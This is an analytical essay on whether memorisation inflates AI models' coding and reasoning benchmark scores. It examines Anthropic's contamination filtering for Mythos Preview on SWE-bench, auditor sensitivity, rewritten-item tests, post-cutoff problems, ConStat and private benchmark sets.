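At a threshold of 0.7, the shared filter leaves about 344 ordinary problems and 16 memorised ones, which gives a false lead of about 4.5 points (16 / 360). At stricter thresholds the lead almost disappears. If Mythos Preview's lead had come entirely from memory and Anthropic's auditor had been as good as this simulated judge, Anthropic's chart would have shown the lead shrinking to almost nothing. Anthropic reports that the lead remained substantial at every threshold, so the simulation does not show that Anthropic's method would miss a gain that came from memory.

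### Judges that would still preserve a false lead

Dupree's general concern still holds after the correction. At 0.7, nearly half of the simulated lead remains, all of it false, and a worse judge would leave more.

Suppose the judge cannot detect memorisation, so memorised problems get the same range of scores as the others. It then removes the same share of both groups at every threshold. The false lead stays at about 10 points throughout, and the chart looks the same as it would for a model that had really improved.

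A judge that recognises only copied text is more realistic. Suppose the newer model reproduced 20 of its 50 memorised fixes word for word and reworded the other 30. The judge gives the copies its highest score and scores the reworded fixes like ordinary solutions. Once the threshold drops below the highest score, the filter removes the 20 copies. Lowering the threshold further removes reworded and ordinary solutions at the same rate, so the false lead stays at 30 / 480, or about 6.3 points.

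Anthropic's published results show a modest drop and then a lasting lead, which would fit this second judge fairly well. They would also fit a model that had memorised a few solutions but whose other gains were genuine.

Anthropic's auditor may miss solutions that a model recalls but rewords, because it compares only the two patches and checks for copied code and comments. In experiments by Meeus and colleagues, text comparison missed most functional memorisation. An AI judge should do better, but Anthropic hasn't reported how much better.

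### How poor the auditor would have to be

We can turn the calculation round and ask how many memorised problems the auditor must have missed if memory explained Mythos Preview's whole lead. Let $L_0$ be the lead before filtering, $L_1$ the lead afterwards and r the share of problems that the filter removed. In a benchmark of N problems, the newer model's extra solutions number $L_0N$ before filtering and $L_1N(1-r)$ afterwards. If all of them came from memory, the share that survived is the share that the auditor missed, so its sensitivity was

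$$s = 1-\frac{L_1}{L_0}(1-r)$$

On Verified, the lead of 13.1 points amounts to about 65 problems. If it narrowed by the full 3.5 points and the filter removed 8% of the benchmark, the sensitivity would be 1 − (9.6 / 13.1) × 0.92, or 33%. If the filter removed 15%, it would be 38%. Memory could therefore explain the whole lead only if the auditor caught no more than roughly a third of the problems that Mythos Preview had solved from memory. The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives:

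| Benchmark | Lead before filtering | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 | Highest sensitivity at which memory could explain the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 points | 9.6 points | 33–38% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | 42–46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24.4 points | 20.9 points | 21–27% |

These are break-even figures, not estimates of how good the auditor was. They depend on several assumptions:

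- Mythos Preview would have failed every problem it solved from memory.
- It solved everything that Opus 4.6 solved.
- Each problem counts as solved or unsolved, although the published scores are averages over five attempts.
- The lead on each benchmark narrowed by the full 3.5 points.

The break-even sensitivity is lower if the lead on Verified narrowed by less than 3.5 points, or if Opus 4.6 solved some problems that Mythos Preview failed. With ten such problems and 8% of the benchmark removed, for example, it drops from 33% to about 29%.

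The sensitivity here applies to a whole problem across all its attempts, so a figure below a third is less likely unless the model reworded the fix every time.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole lead on Pro. Mythos Preview solved about 178 more Pro problems than Opus 4.6, and for memorisation to explain all of them, the auditor would have had to miss at least 130 problems solved from memory. Pro's patches are also much longer than Verified's and harder to memorise.

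The figures for Pro are inconsistent, however. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Anthropic's chart implies an unfiltered score of 84.8% for Mythos Preview on Pro, while the card's results table gives 77.8%. According to the chart's caption, the two should match. Anthropic may have used different runs for the chart, in which case the reported narrowing doesn't apply to the headline scores. If Opus 4.6's score was the same in both, Mythos Preview's larger lead in the chart would reduce the break-even sensitivity a little further.

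### Memory could explain part of the lead

Memory doesn't have to explain the whole lead to matter. If the lead on Verified narrowed by 3.5 points, the filter removed between 21 and 25 of the 65 or so extra problems that Mythos Preview solved. Some of those flags were probably correct and others were mistakes. If we assume a sensitivity, we can use the earlier correction for imperfect judges to estimate how many of these extra solutions came from memory:

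| Auditor's sensitivity | Extra problems solved from memory | Part of the 13.1-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 25 | 5 points |
| 60% | 33–35 | 7 points |
| 40% | 52–60 | 10–12 points |

For example, a judge with 60% sensitivity would catch about 20 of 33 memorised problems, and false flags on the other 32 would bring the total to 21. About half of the lead on Verified would then come from memory. The filtered lead would still be 9.6 points, which would overstate the real improvement by about 3 points because 13 memorised problems would remain in the benchmark.

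The table uses the same rate of wrong flags for Mythos Preview's honest extra solutions as for other problems. The auditor may wrongly flag these solutions more often, since they are all correct patches. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them, memory would contribute 4 to 6 points at 60% sensitivity, instead of 7. Even so, Anthropic's figures can rule out memory as the explanation for the whole lead only if the auditor was reasonably sensitive, and they can't rule out a substantial contribution from memory.

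### A check that does not depend on the auditor

*How good is Mythos?* checks Mythos Preview's score against the 82 or so Verified problems that OpenAI found seriously flawed. The model passed about 469 problems on average, but only 418 are not on OpenAI's list, so it must have passed at least 51 of the flawed ones. Opus 4.6 passed about 404, so it could have reached its score without passing any of them.

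*How good is Mythos?* concludes that Anthropic's claim about memorisation is probably incompatible with these flaws, at least for Verified. The argument is somewhat convincing, because a model could pass a flawed problem by recalling one hidden name, such as `edit_only`, without the auditor noticing.

But a model can still pass a flawed problem. OpenAI selected the problems it reviewed because o3 did not solve them consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A stronger model may guess a missing name from the project's conventions, or implement an unrequested feature because similar code elsewhere has it. Opus 4.6 probably passed some of the flawed problems too, in which case they account for less of the lead than the totals might suggest.

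Comparing the two models separately on the 82 flawed problems and the 418 others would show how much of the lead comes from the flawed ones. If most of it does, a tester could look for hidden names and requirements in Mythos Preview's patches and check whether the model could have inferred them from the code or the issue.

### A stable lead does not validate the judge

Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect, but sees a reason to trust the result in the lead holding at every threshold. Varying the threshold answers the objection that Anthropic might have chosen a convenient cut-off, but every threshold uses the same scores. If the auditor gives low scores to reworded fixes, a stricter threshold will remove many ordinary problems along with them, and the lead will hardly change.

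The shape of the curve can still be informative. If the auditor can rank memorised problems above ordinary ones at all, a stricter threshold should remove memorised problems faster than ordinary ones, so a false lead should shrink. In the corrected version of Dupree's simulation, the false lead falls to 2.7 points once half the problems are removed. If Mythos Preview still led by 9.6 points with half of Verified removed, memory could explain its whole original lead only if the auditor had caught at most 63% of the memorised problems, compared with the 50% that guessing would have caught.

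Results from that part of the curve would therefore be more useful than those at 0.7, but Anthropic gives no figures for it in the text. Very strict thresholds are less useful because few problems remain. If the newer model solves everything the older one does, a 10-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way with 100 problems and about 11 with 30. Anthropic attributes the instability at the far left of the chart, where fewer than about 30 problems remain, to small samples.

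The scores also look odd if we read them as probabilities. *How good is Mythos?* measured Anthropic's chart and estimated a median score of 35% for Verified and 42% for Pro. Since half of the problems score at least that high, at least one of the models would have memorised 17% or more of Verified and 21% or more of Pro. Both figures are higher than the 8–15% that Anthropic's filter removed at 0.7, so on this reading the filter must have left memorised problems in the benchmarks.

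The higher median for Pro is surprising too, because Pro's designers chose projects whose licences make their code less likely to appear in training data. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that either Pro is more contaminated than people expected or the scores are unreliable. Anthropic's method of combining scores could also have raised the median, because each problem gets the highest score from any attempt by any model, so one mistaken score is enough to raise it. Pro's longer patches may also contain more text that matches the gold patch by chance.

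### Filtering changes the difficulty of the benchmark

The filter doesn't remove a random sample of problems, so it can change the lead even when neither model has memorised anything. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, and both models solve all 200 of the easy ones. Of the 300 hard problems, A solves 200 and B solves 250, so B leads by 10 points. Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of the easy problems, because their short fixes match the gold patch, and 2% of the hard ones. The filter leaves 160 easy and 294 hard problems, and B's lead grows to 10.8 points.

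This kind of increase can hide a memorised gain. If filtering removes some memorised problems and some easy ones, the two effects partly cancel, and the lead looks more stable than it should.

False flags can also shrink a lead that doesn't come from memorisation. When only the newer model solves a problem, only that model has a correct patch for the judge to compare with the gold patch. Suppose B has memorised nothing and solves 50 problems that A doesn't. If the judge wrongly flags 20% of those 50 but only 5% of the other 450, removing the flagged problems cuts B's lead from 10 points to about 8.6.

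The narrowing that Anthropic reports could have the same cause. For mistakes alone to cut the lead on Verified from 13.1 to 9.6 points, the auditor would have had to wrongly flag about a third of Mythos Preview's extra solutions, three to eight times the rate for the remaining problems. That seems high, but the auditor could have come close if many of those solutions were short fixes with only one sensible form. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Mythos Preview memorised anything.

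Removing problems flagged for any model is stricter than filtering each model separately, which preserves almost the whole lead in Dupree's simulation. Anthropic describes this shared filter as conservative against Mythos Preview because it also removes problems that the older models may have memorised. But removing problems flagged only for an older model doesn't make the comparison harder for Mythos Preview. If both models solved such a problem, removing it slightly increases Mythos Preview's lead by making the benchmark smaller. If only the older model solved it, removing it increases the lead more, because only the older model loses a correct answer.

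### What to publish with a filtered comparison

The most useful addition would be a count of how the two models did on the problems that the filter removed. Here is an invented example for 500 problems, of which the filter removed 60:

| Result | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 360 | 30 |
| Only the newer model solved it | 45 | 22 |
| Only the older model solved it | 5 | 2 |
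| Neither model solved it | 30 | 6 |

The newer model's lead is (67 − 7) / 500, or 12 points, on the full benchmark and (45 − 5) / 440, or 9.1 points, after filtering. The filter removed 22 of the 67 problems that only the newer model solved, about a third, but less than a tenth of those that both models solved. It matters whether the newer model's patches for those 22 problems contain copied comments or are merely obvious fixes.

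A developer could publish such counts for several thresholds, along with the lead and its margin of error at each. For models tested several times on each problem, the developer could give the number of successful attempts instead.

The reader also needs the judge's error rates for the full procedure, with separate figures for problems that only one model solved. If the judge's sensitivity can't be measured well, a table like the one for Verified above can show how much of the lead would remain for a range of plausible values. Readers can then see which assumption about the judge a conclusion depends on, as in "memory explains less than half of the lead if the judge catches at least 60% of memorised problems".

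Publishing the problem IDs and scores would let other people apply a different judge to the same problems. For a public benchmark like Verified, the IDs reveal little that isn't already available. If the developer also released the models' patches, outsiders could look for reworded fixes among the problems the judge didn't flag.

A second detector can help estimate how many cases the first one missed. *How good is Mythos?* proposes asking the model to explain the solution from the problem description, without the codebase, and having an AI judge assess the answer. Suppose the patch auditor correctly identifies 30 memorised problems and this recall test correctly identifies 20, with 12 in common. The auditor then caught 12 of the 20 problems found by the recall test, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all memorised problems, its 30 detections suggest a total of about 50. The two methods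 together found 38, which leaves about 12 undetected.

The estimate works only if the detectors miss different cases. If both catch solutions that the model memorised word for word and miss those it memorised only in part, the true total is higher than 50. Anthropic's auditor and its rule for copied comments would be a poor pair because both look for distinctive comments.

### Later system cards leave the objection open

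Anthropic has not published the missing error rates in its later system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 and the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both rely on the Mythos Preview analysis. That analysis covered older models, so it can't show how many problems the new ones solved from memory. Neither card gives filtered SWE-bench scores for its new models.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports 96.0% on Verified and 79.2% on Pro, and its SWE-bench section doesn't mention memorisation screening. At 96.0%, the model passed 480 Verified problems, including at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed. Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, or two or three fewer problems, so a few memorised solutions that an auditor missed could reverse the models' order.

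By September, Anthropic had dropped Verified from the SWE-bench section of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but it kept Pro and Multilingual.

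## Test the model on rewritten, new or private problems

A tester can estimate how far memory inflates a model's benchmark score by comparing it with the model's score on equally hard problems that it has never seen. If a model solves 80% of a public benchmark but only 72% of the unseen problems, memory probably accounts for about 8 points of its benchmark score. Nobody has to judge which individual answers were memorised, so the estimate doesn't depend on a judge's error rates. It also covers cases like `edit_only`, where a model may pass because it remembers a single detail.

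Testers can rewrite old problems, wait for new ones or use unpublished ones. The hard part is finding problems that are unfamiliar to the model but otherwise match the originals.

### Rewrite the items and subtract the scores

A test with rewritten items works like this:

1. Choose benchmark items at random.
2. Change each item so that the stored answer becomes wrong but the work needed to solve it stays about the same.
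3. Write a new reference solution and check it.
4. Run the model on both versions under the same conditions.
5. Subtract the rewritten score from the original score.

The result combines two effects:

$$\text{original score} - \text{rewritten score} = \text{inflation from memory} + \text{added difficulty}$$

The tester sees only the total. If the rewrites are harder than the originals, memory looks more important than it is, and if they are easier, they can hide it completely. Take the model that scores 80% with 8 points of help from memory:

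| Rewritten items | Rewritten score | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as the originals | 72% | 8 points |
| Harder, costing 5 points | 67% | 13 points |
| Easier, adding 10 points | 82% | −2 points |

Rewording a problem without changing its answer takes less work, but a model that recognises the problem can still give the answer it memorised.

### Anthropic's CharXiv remix

Anthropic used rewritten items to check Claude Mythos Preview's score on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered out training images that matched the benchmark's images, but when it then searched the full pretraining data for items with distinctive answers, it found most of the question-answer pairs as text.

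To see whether this exposure mattered, Anthropic changed the question or the image by hand in 100 items. For example, a question about the second-highest series in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination had probably not contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's result.

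The remix is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could easily escape it. Each item gives a pair of results, so the precision depends on the share of items, d, that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. With n items, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Mythos Preview scored 86.1% on the whole benchmark without tools. If it got 86% of both versions right and the two results for an item were unrelated, d would be 24%. The results are probably related, because a chart that is hard in one version is likely to be hard in the other, so d might be closer to 10%. With 100 items, the standard error would be 4.9 points if d is 24% and 3.2 points if it is 10%. A drop would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 to 14 points, to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Detecting a 3-point drop would take roughly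 900 to 2,100 items.

On the full benchmark, Mythos Preview led Claude Opus 4.6 by 24.6 points without tools and by 14.3 with them. If that lead had come entirely from memory, the remix would probably have shown it, provided the rewrites were no easier than the originals.

The main weakness of this test is that the rewrites may not be as hard as the originals. When three models from different companies all do better on the rewrites, the rewrites may well be easier, perhaps because people who rewrote the questions by hand also fixed ambiguities in them. Comparing the models' gains would help. If Mythos Preview gained 1 point where the other two gained 6, memorisation might have raised its original score. But the other two may have trained on the same papers, so people who have seen neither version would be a better control.

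Anthropic couldn't run this check on MMMU-Pro, which draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites and uses many images. It found a large fraction of the images in its training data, mostly through textbooks, homework-help sites and crawled documents. Anthropic could readily create variants of similar difficulty for only a few of the questions. It could have rewritten the few charts and figures, but these would not have represented the rest of the benchmark. Anthropic therefore left MMMU-Pro out of the system card, which was reasonable because readers could not have known how much of the score to discount.

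### Studies that did find a drop

*RePro* (2026) compares models on problems from MATH and on rewritten versions whose validity and answers the researchers verified with proofs. On the rewritten versions, Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy fell by 21.1 points on the easiest of MATH's five levels, 12.0 on the second and 10.5 on the third. Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy at every level, by up to 15.1 points. Some other models improved, often because the new versions stated the conditions more clearly, used standard notation or relied less on a diagram.

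Added difficulty, as far as *RePro* could measure it, explains little of these drops. Accuracy losses were almost uncorrelated with how much the wording or numbers had changed, and only weakly correlated with the complexity of the solution. But small models can be sensitive to wording even on problems they have never seen. A tester can check for this by rewriting problems known to be new to the model in the same way, and if scores fall as much on those, memorisation isn't the cause.

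Accuracy can also fall on rewritten code for reasons other than memorisation. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), every model did worse at reasoning about repository code after the researchers changed the inputs and outputs but kept the logic. The paper attributes this to memorisation. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) also found lower accuracy on minimally changed items from CRUXEval, a public test of predicting what short programs do. But it found that models use variable names as clues to what code means. Replacing helpful names with meaningless ones removes those clues, so even a model that had memorised nothing would do worse.

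Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour can still make it less familiar to a model for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B fixed fewer bugs when `for` loops became `while` loops. This may be because the model had memorised the original programs, or because it is better at handling `for` loops.

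Careful rewriting can limit these problems. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model renames variables, restructures the code, deletes comments and changes constants and inputs. A rewritten test is valid only if:

- it runs without errors
- its new expected results are correct for the changed logic
- it calls the same library functions in the same order as the original

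The last rule is meant to keep the amount of reasoning constant, but awkward numbers can still make a calculation harder.

A SWE-bench item would take much more work to rewrite. The agent reads the whole project, so rewording the issue leaves the familiar code in place. To invalidate a memorised fix, a tester has to change the bug, the surrounding code and the tests together. PatchBench does part of this by moving old security bugs into newer code.

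### Use problems from after the training cutoff

Testers can avoid rewriting problems by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data cutoff. Contest problems are convenient for this because their publication dates are known.

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six proof problems, took place on 21 and 22 March, after Mythos Preview's training data ended. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, averaged over ten attempts at each problem, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three AI models graded the proofs, and the lowest grade counted. Two of the three were Claude models, which might have favoured Mythos Preview, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no issues in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 proofs.

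Both Claude models faced the same new problems, so neither memorised solutions nor a change in difficulty can easily explain the 55-point gap between them. However, six problems are a small sample, even with ten attempts at each. The result also doesn't show how much memorisation inflates scores on older benchmarks. To measure that, Anthropic would have had to compare scores on this contest with scores on earlier olympiads of the same difficulty.

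Coding benchmarks can collect new problems continuously. *SWE-rebench* (2025) gathers them from GitHub with an automated pipeline, and its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. SWE-bench-Live similarly automates everything from creating each task to setting up the software it needs. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) explains that this lets the benchmark's creators keep adding recent problems.

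If a model scores lower on one of these benchmarks than on SWE-bench, the gap can't be used to estimate memorisation, because the benchmarks differ in more than the age of their problems. *SWE-rebench* notes that developers often tune their agent software on parts of SWE-bench. An agent tuned this way will do worse on a new benchmark even if its model has memorised nothing. Liang and colleagues' comparison of old and recent issues from the same projects is closer to what a tester needs.

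Difficulty can also drift over time. Contest organisers may set harder problems, and the easy bugs in a mature project may already have been fixed. An older model can help measure the drift. Suppose a model with training data up to 2025 solves 70% of problems from 2024 and 55% of problems from 2026, while a model whose data ended in 2023 solves 40% and 30% of the same sets. The older model can't have memorised either set, so its 10-point drop suggests that the 2026 problems are harder. Memory might explain only about 5 points of the newer model's 15-point drop.

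New problems aren't always unseen, as some of the AIME 2025 problems showed. Cutoff dates are also less exact than they look, because a developer may add newer material in post-training and outsiders can't verify the date. We shouldn't expect scores to fall suddenly at the cutoff, because people keep discussing and copying a bug fix for years. A model will probably have seen fewer copies of a fix from the month before its data ended than of one from five years earlier.

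### ConStat corrects for difficulty with other models

Subtracting the older model's drop, as in the last example, assumes that harder problems lower every model's score by the same number of points, but a strong model may lose more or less than a weak one. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) avoids this assumption by using many models to learn how scores on one benchmark relate to scores on another.

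They also define contamination differently, as benchmark performance that is artificially inflated and doesn't generalise to similar problems, whatever the cause. A model that trained on every item but scored no higher as a result would not count as contaminated. A model that hadn't trained on any of them might, for example if its developer had tried many versions and kept the one with the best benchmark score.

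ConStat needs a reference benchmark that resembles the original, and a set of reference models to test on both. It fits a smooth curve, H, that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the reference benchmark. The estimated inflation is

$$\delta = \text{actual score on the original} - H(\text{score on the reference benchmark})$$

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Based on the reference models, a model at that level should score 37% on the original benchmark, which is evidently harder, but this one scores 72%. Its estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, whereas subtracting 60 from 72 would give 12. ConStat then resamples both the problems and the reference models many times to check whether the excess could be due to chance.

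The choice of reference benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can find. Reworded items reveal a model that has learned the exact text. Newly written problems of the same type also reveal a model that can handle rewordings but has still learned the benchmark's particular problems. A different benchmark for the same skill can detect the broadest range of inflation, but its results are harder to interpret. For example, ConStat estimated that Phi-2's score on GSM8K was inflated by 39.5 points compared with MathQA, another maths benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this is because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to choose an option immediately on the team's version of MathQA.

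The researchers validated ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately trained on benchmark items or reworded copies. With newly written problems as the reference, it detected 98.4% of the models. With reworded items as the reference, it detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original text. Its estimates of score inflation closely followed the true inflation, which the researchers measured by training on half of each benchmark and holding back the other half. All 61 models were contaminated, so this experiment gives ConStat's sensitivity but not its false-positive rate.

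The experiment also shows that rewording can miss much of the inflation. Among models trained on GSM8K that the reworded test flagged, newly written problems gave an inflation estimate that was on average 2.28 times as large as the reworded test's. Anthropic's CharXiv remix went further than rewording by changing the answers. But many of the altered questions presumably still used the original charts, so a model trained on those charts could have kept some of its advantage.

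Dekoninck and colleagues applied ConStat to public models and found scores inflated by about 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a science test. These figures are relative to the other models, so ConStat would detect no inflation if all the reference models had gained equally from memorising a benchmark. This limitation matters for SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found signs of exposure in models from three companies. A new model that outperforms every reference model is also hard to assess, because there are no comparable models to fit the curve to.

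### What private problems can reveal

A benchmark's creators can keep some problems secret and compare scores on the public and private sets. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided their benchmark into three parts:

| Set | Problems | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Problems and results published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, kept to test for overfitting |
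| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Results published, problems private |

The held-out set is the closest match to the public one, but Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, states that held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards. If they did, a gap between scores on the two sets could show that developers had trained on or tuned for the published tasks, but not how much models remember from the projects themselves. The held-out tasks are secret, but the projects they come from are on the public web, fixes included, so models could have learned those fixes too.

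The commercial set avoids this because its code was never public. These are scores from Scale AI's two leaderboards in autumn 2026, for four models that it tested with the same agent software on both sets:

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 points |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 points |
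| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points |

Each gap has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. All four models do worse on the commercial set, but startup code differs from the code in the public set. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of enterprise codebases. Faulty tasks could also contribute, but OpenAI audited only the public set, so we don't know whether the commercial set has more or fewer of them.

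The differences between the models' gaps are more interesting, because extra difficulty should affect all of them. GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the public set and trails it by 3.7 on the commercial one. This could mean that GPT-5.4 benefits more from memory, or that Opus 4.6 is better at the kind of code startups write. It could also be luck, because the 10.9-point difference between their gaps barely exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points and is the largest of the six possible comparisons.

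Such comparisons are only meaningful if the test conditions match. In Deng and colleagues' tables, GPT-5 scores 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial one, a gap of 26 points. Scale Labs reports 23.1% and 14.9%, a gap of 8 points. Scale Labs says it limited some of its runs to 50 turns and others to 250, and settings like these probably explain much of the difference between the two gaps.

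### When a developer cites its own benchmarks

Developers can also test models on their own private benchmarks. Anthropic supports its conclusion about SWE-bench by citing similar gains on internal benchmarks that it says are not in any training data. OpenAI has promised to invest in privately written benchmarks such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the solutions.

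This evidence deserves some weight because a developer, unlike outsiders, can search its training data. But Anthropic doesn't name the internal benchmarks or give the scores in its discussion of memorisation, so readers can't check whether the problems resemble SWE-bench, whether the tests are sound, or whether other internal benchmarks showed smaller gains. A developer may also use an internal benchmark repeatedly to choose between versions of a model. The scores can then be inflated in ConStat's sense even if the problems never enter the training data.

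Outsiders with access to a model can check a claim of general improvement by testing the model on their own private problems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, so most researchers couldn't do this. Testing through a developer's service also sends the problems to the developer, which makes them less private each time.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. A developer could publish most of this for an internal benchmark without revealing the problems. The developer could also let an independent tester hold the problems and run the models, then release each set once it no longer needs to be secret.
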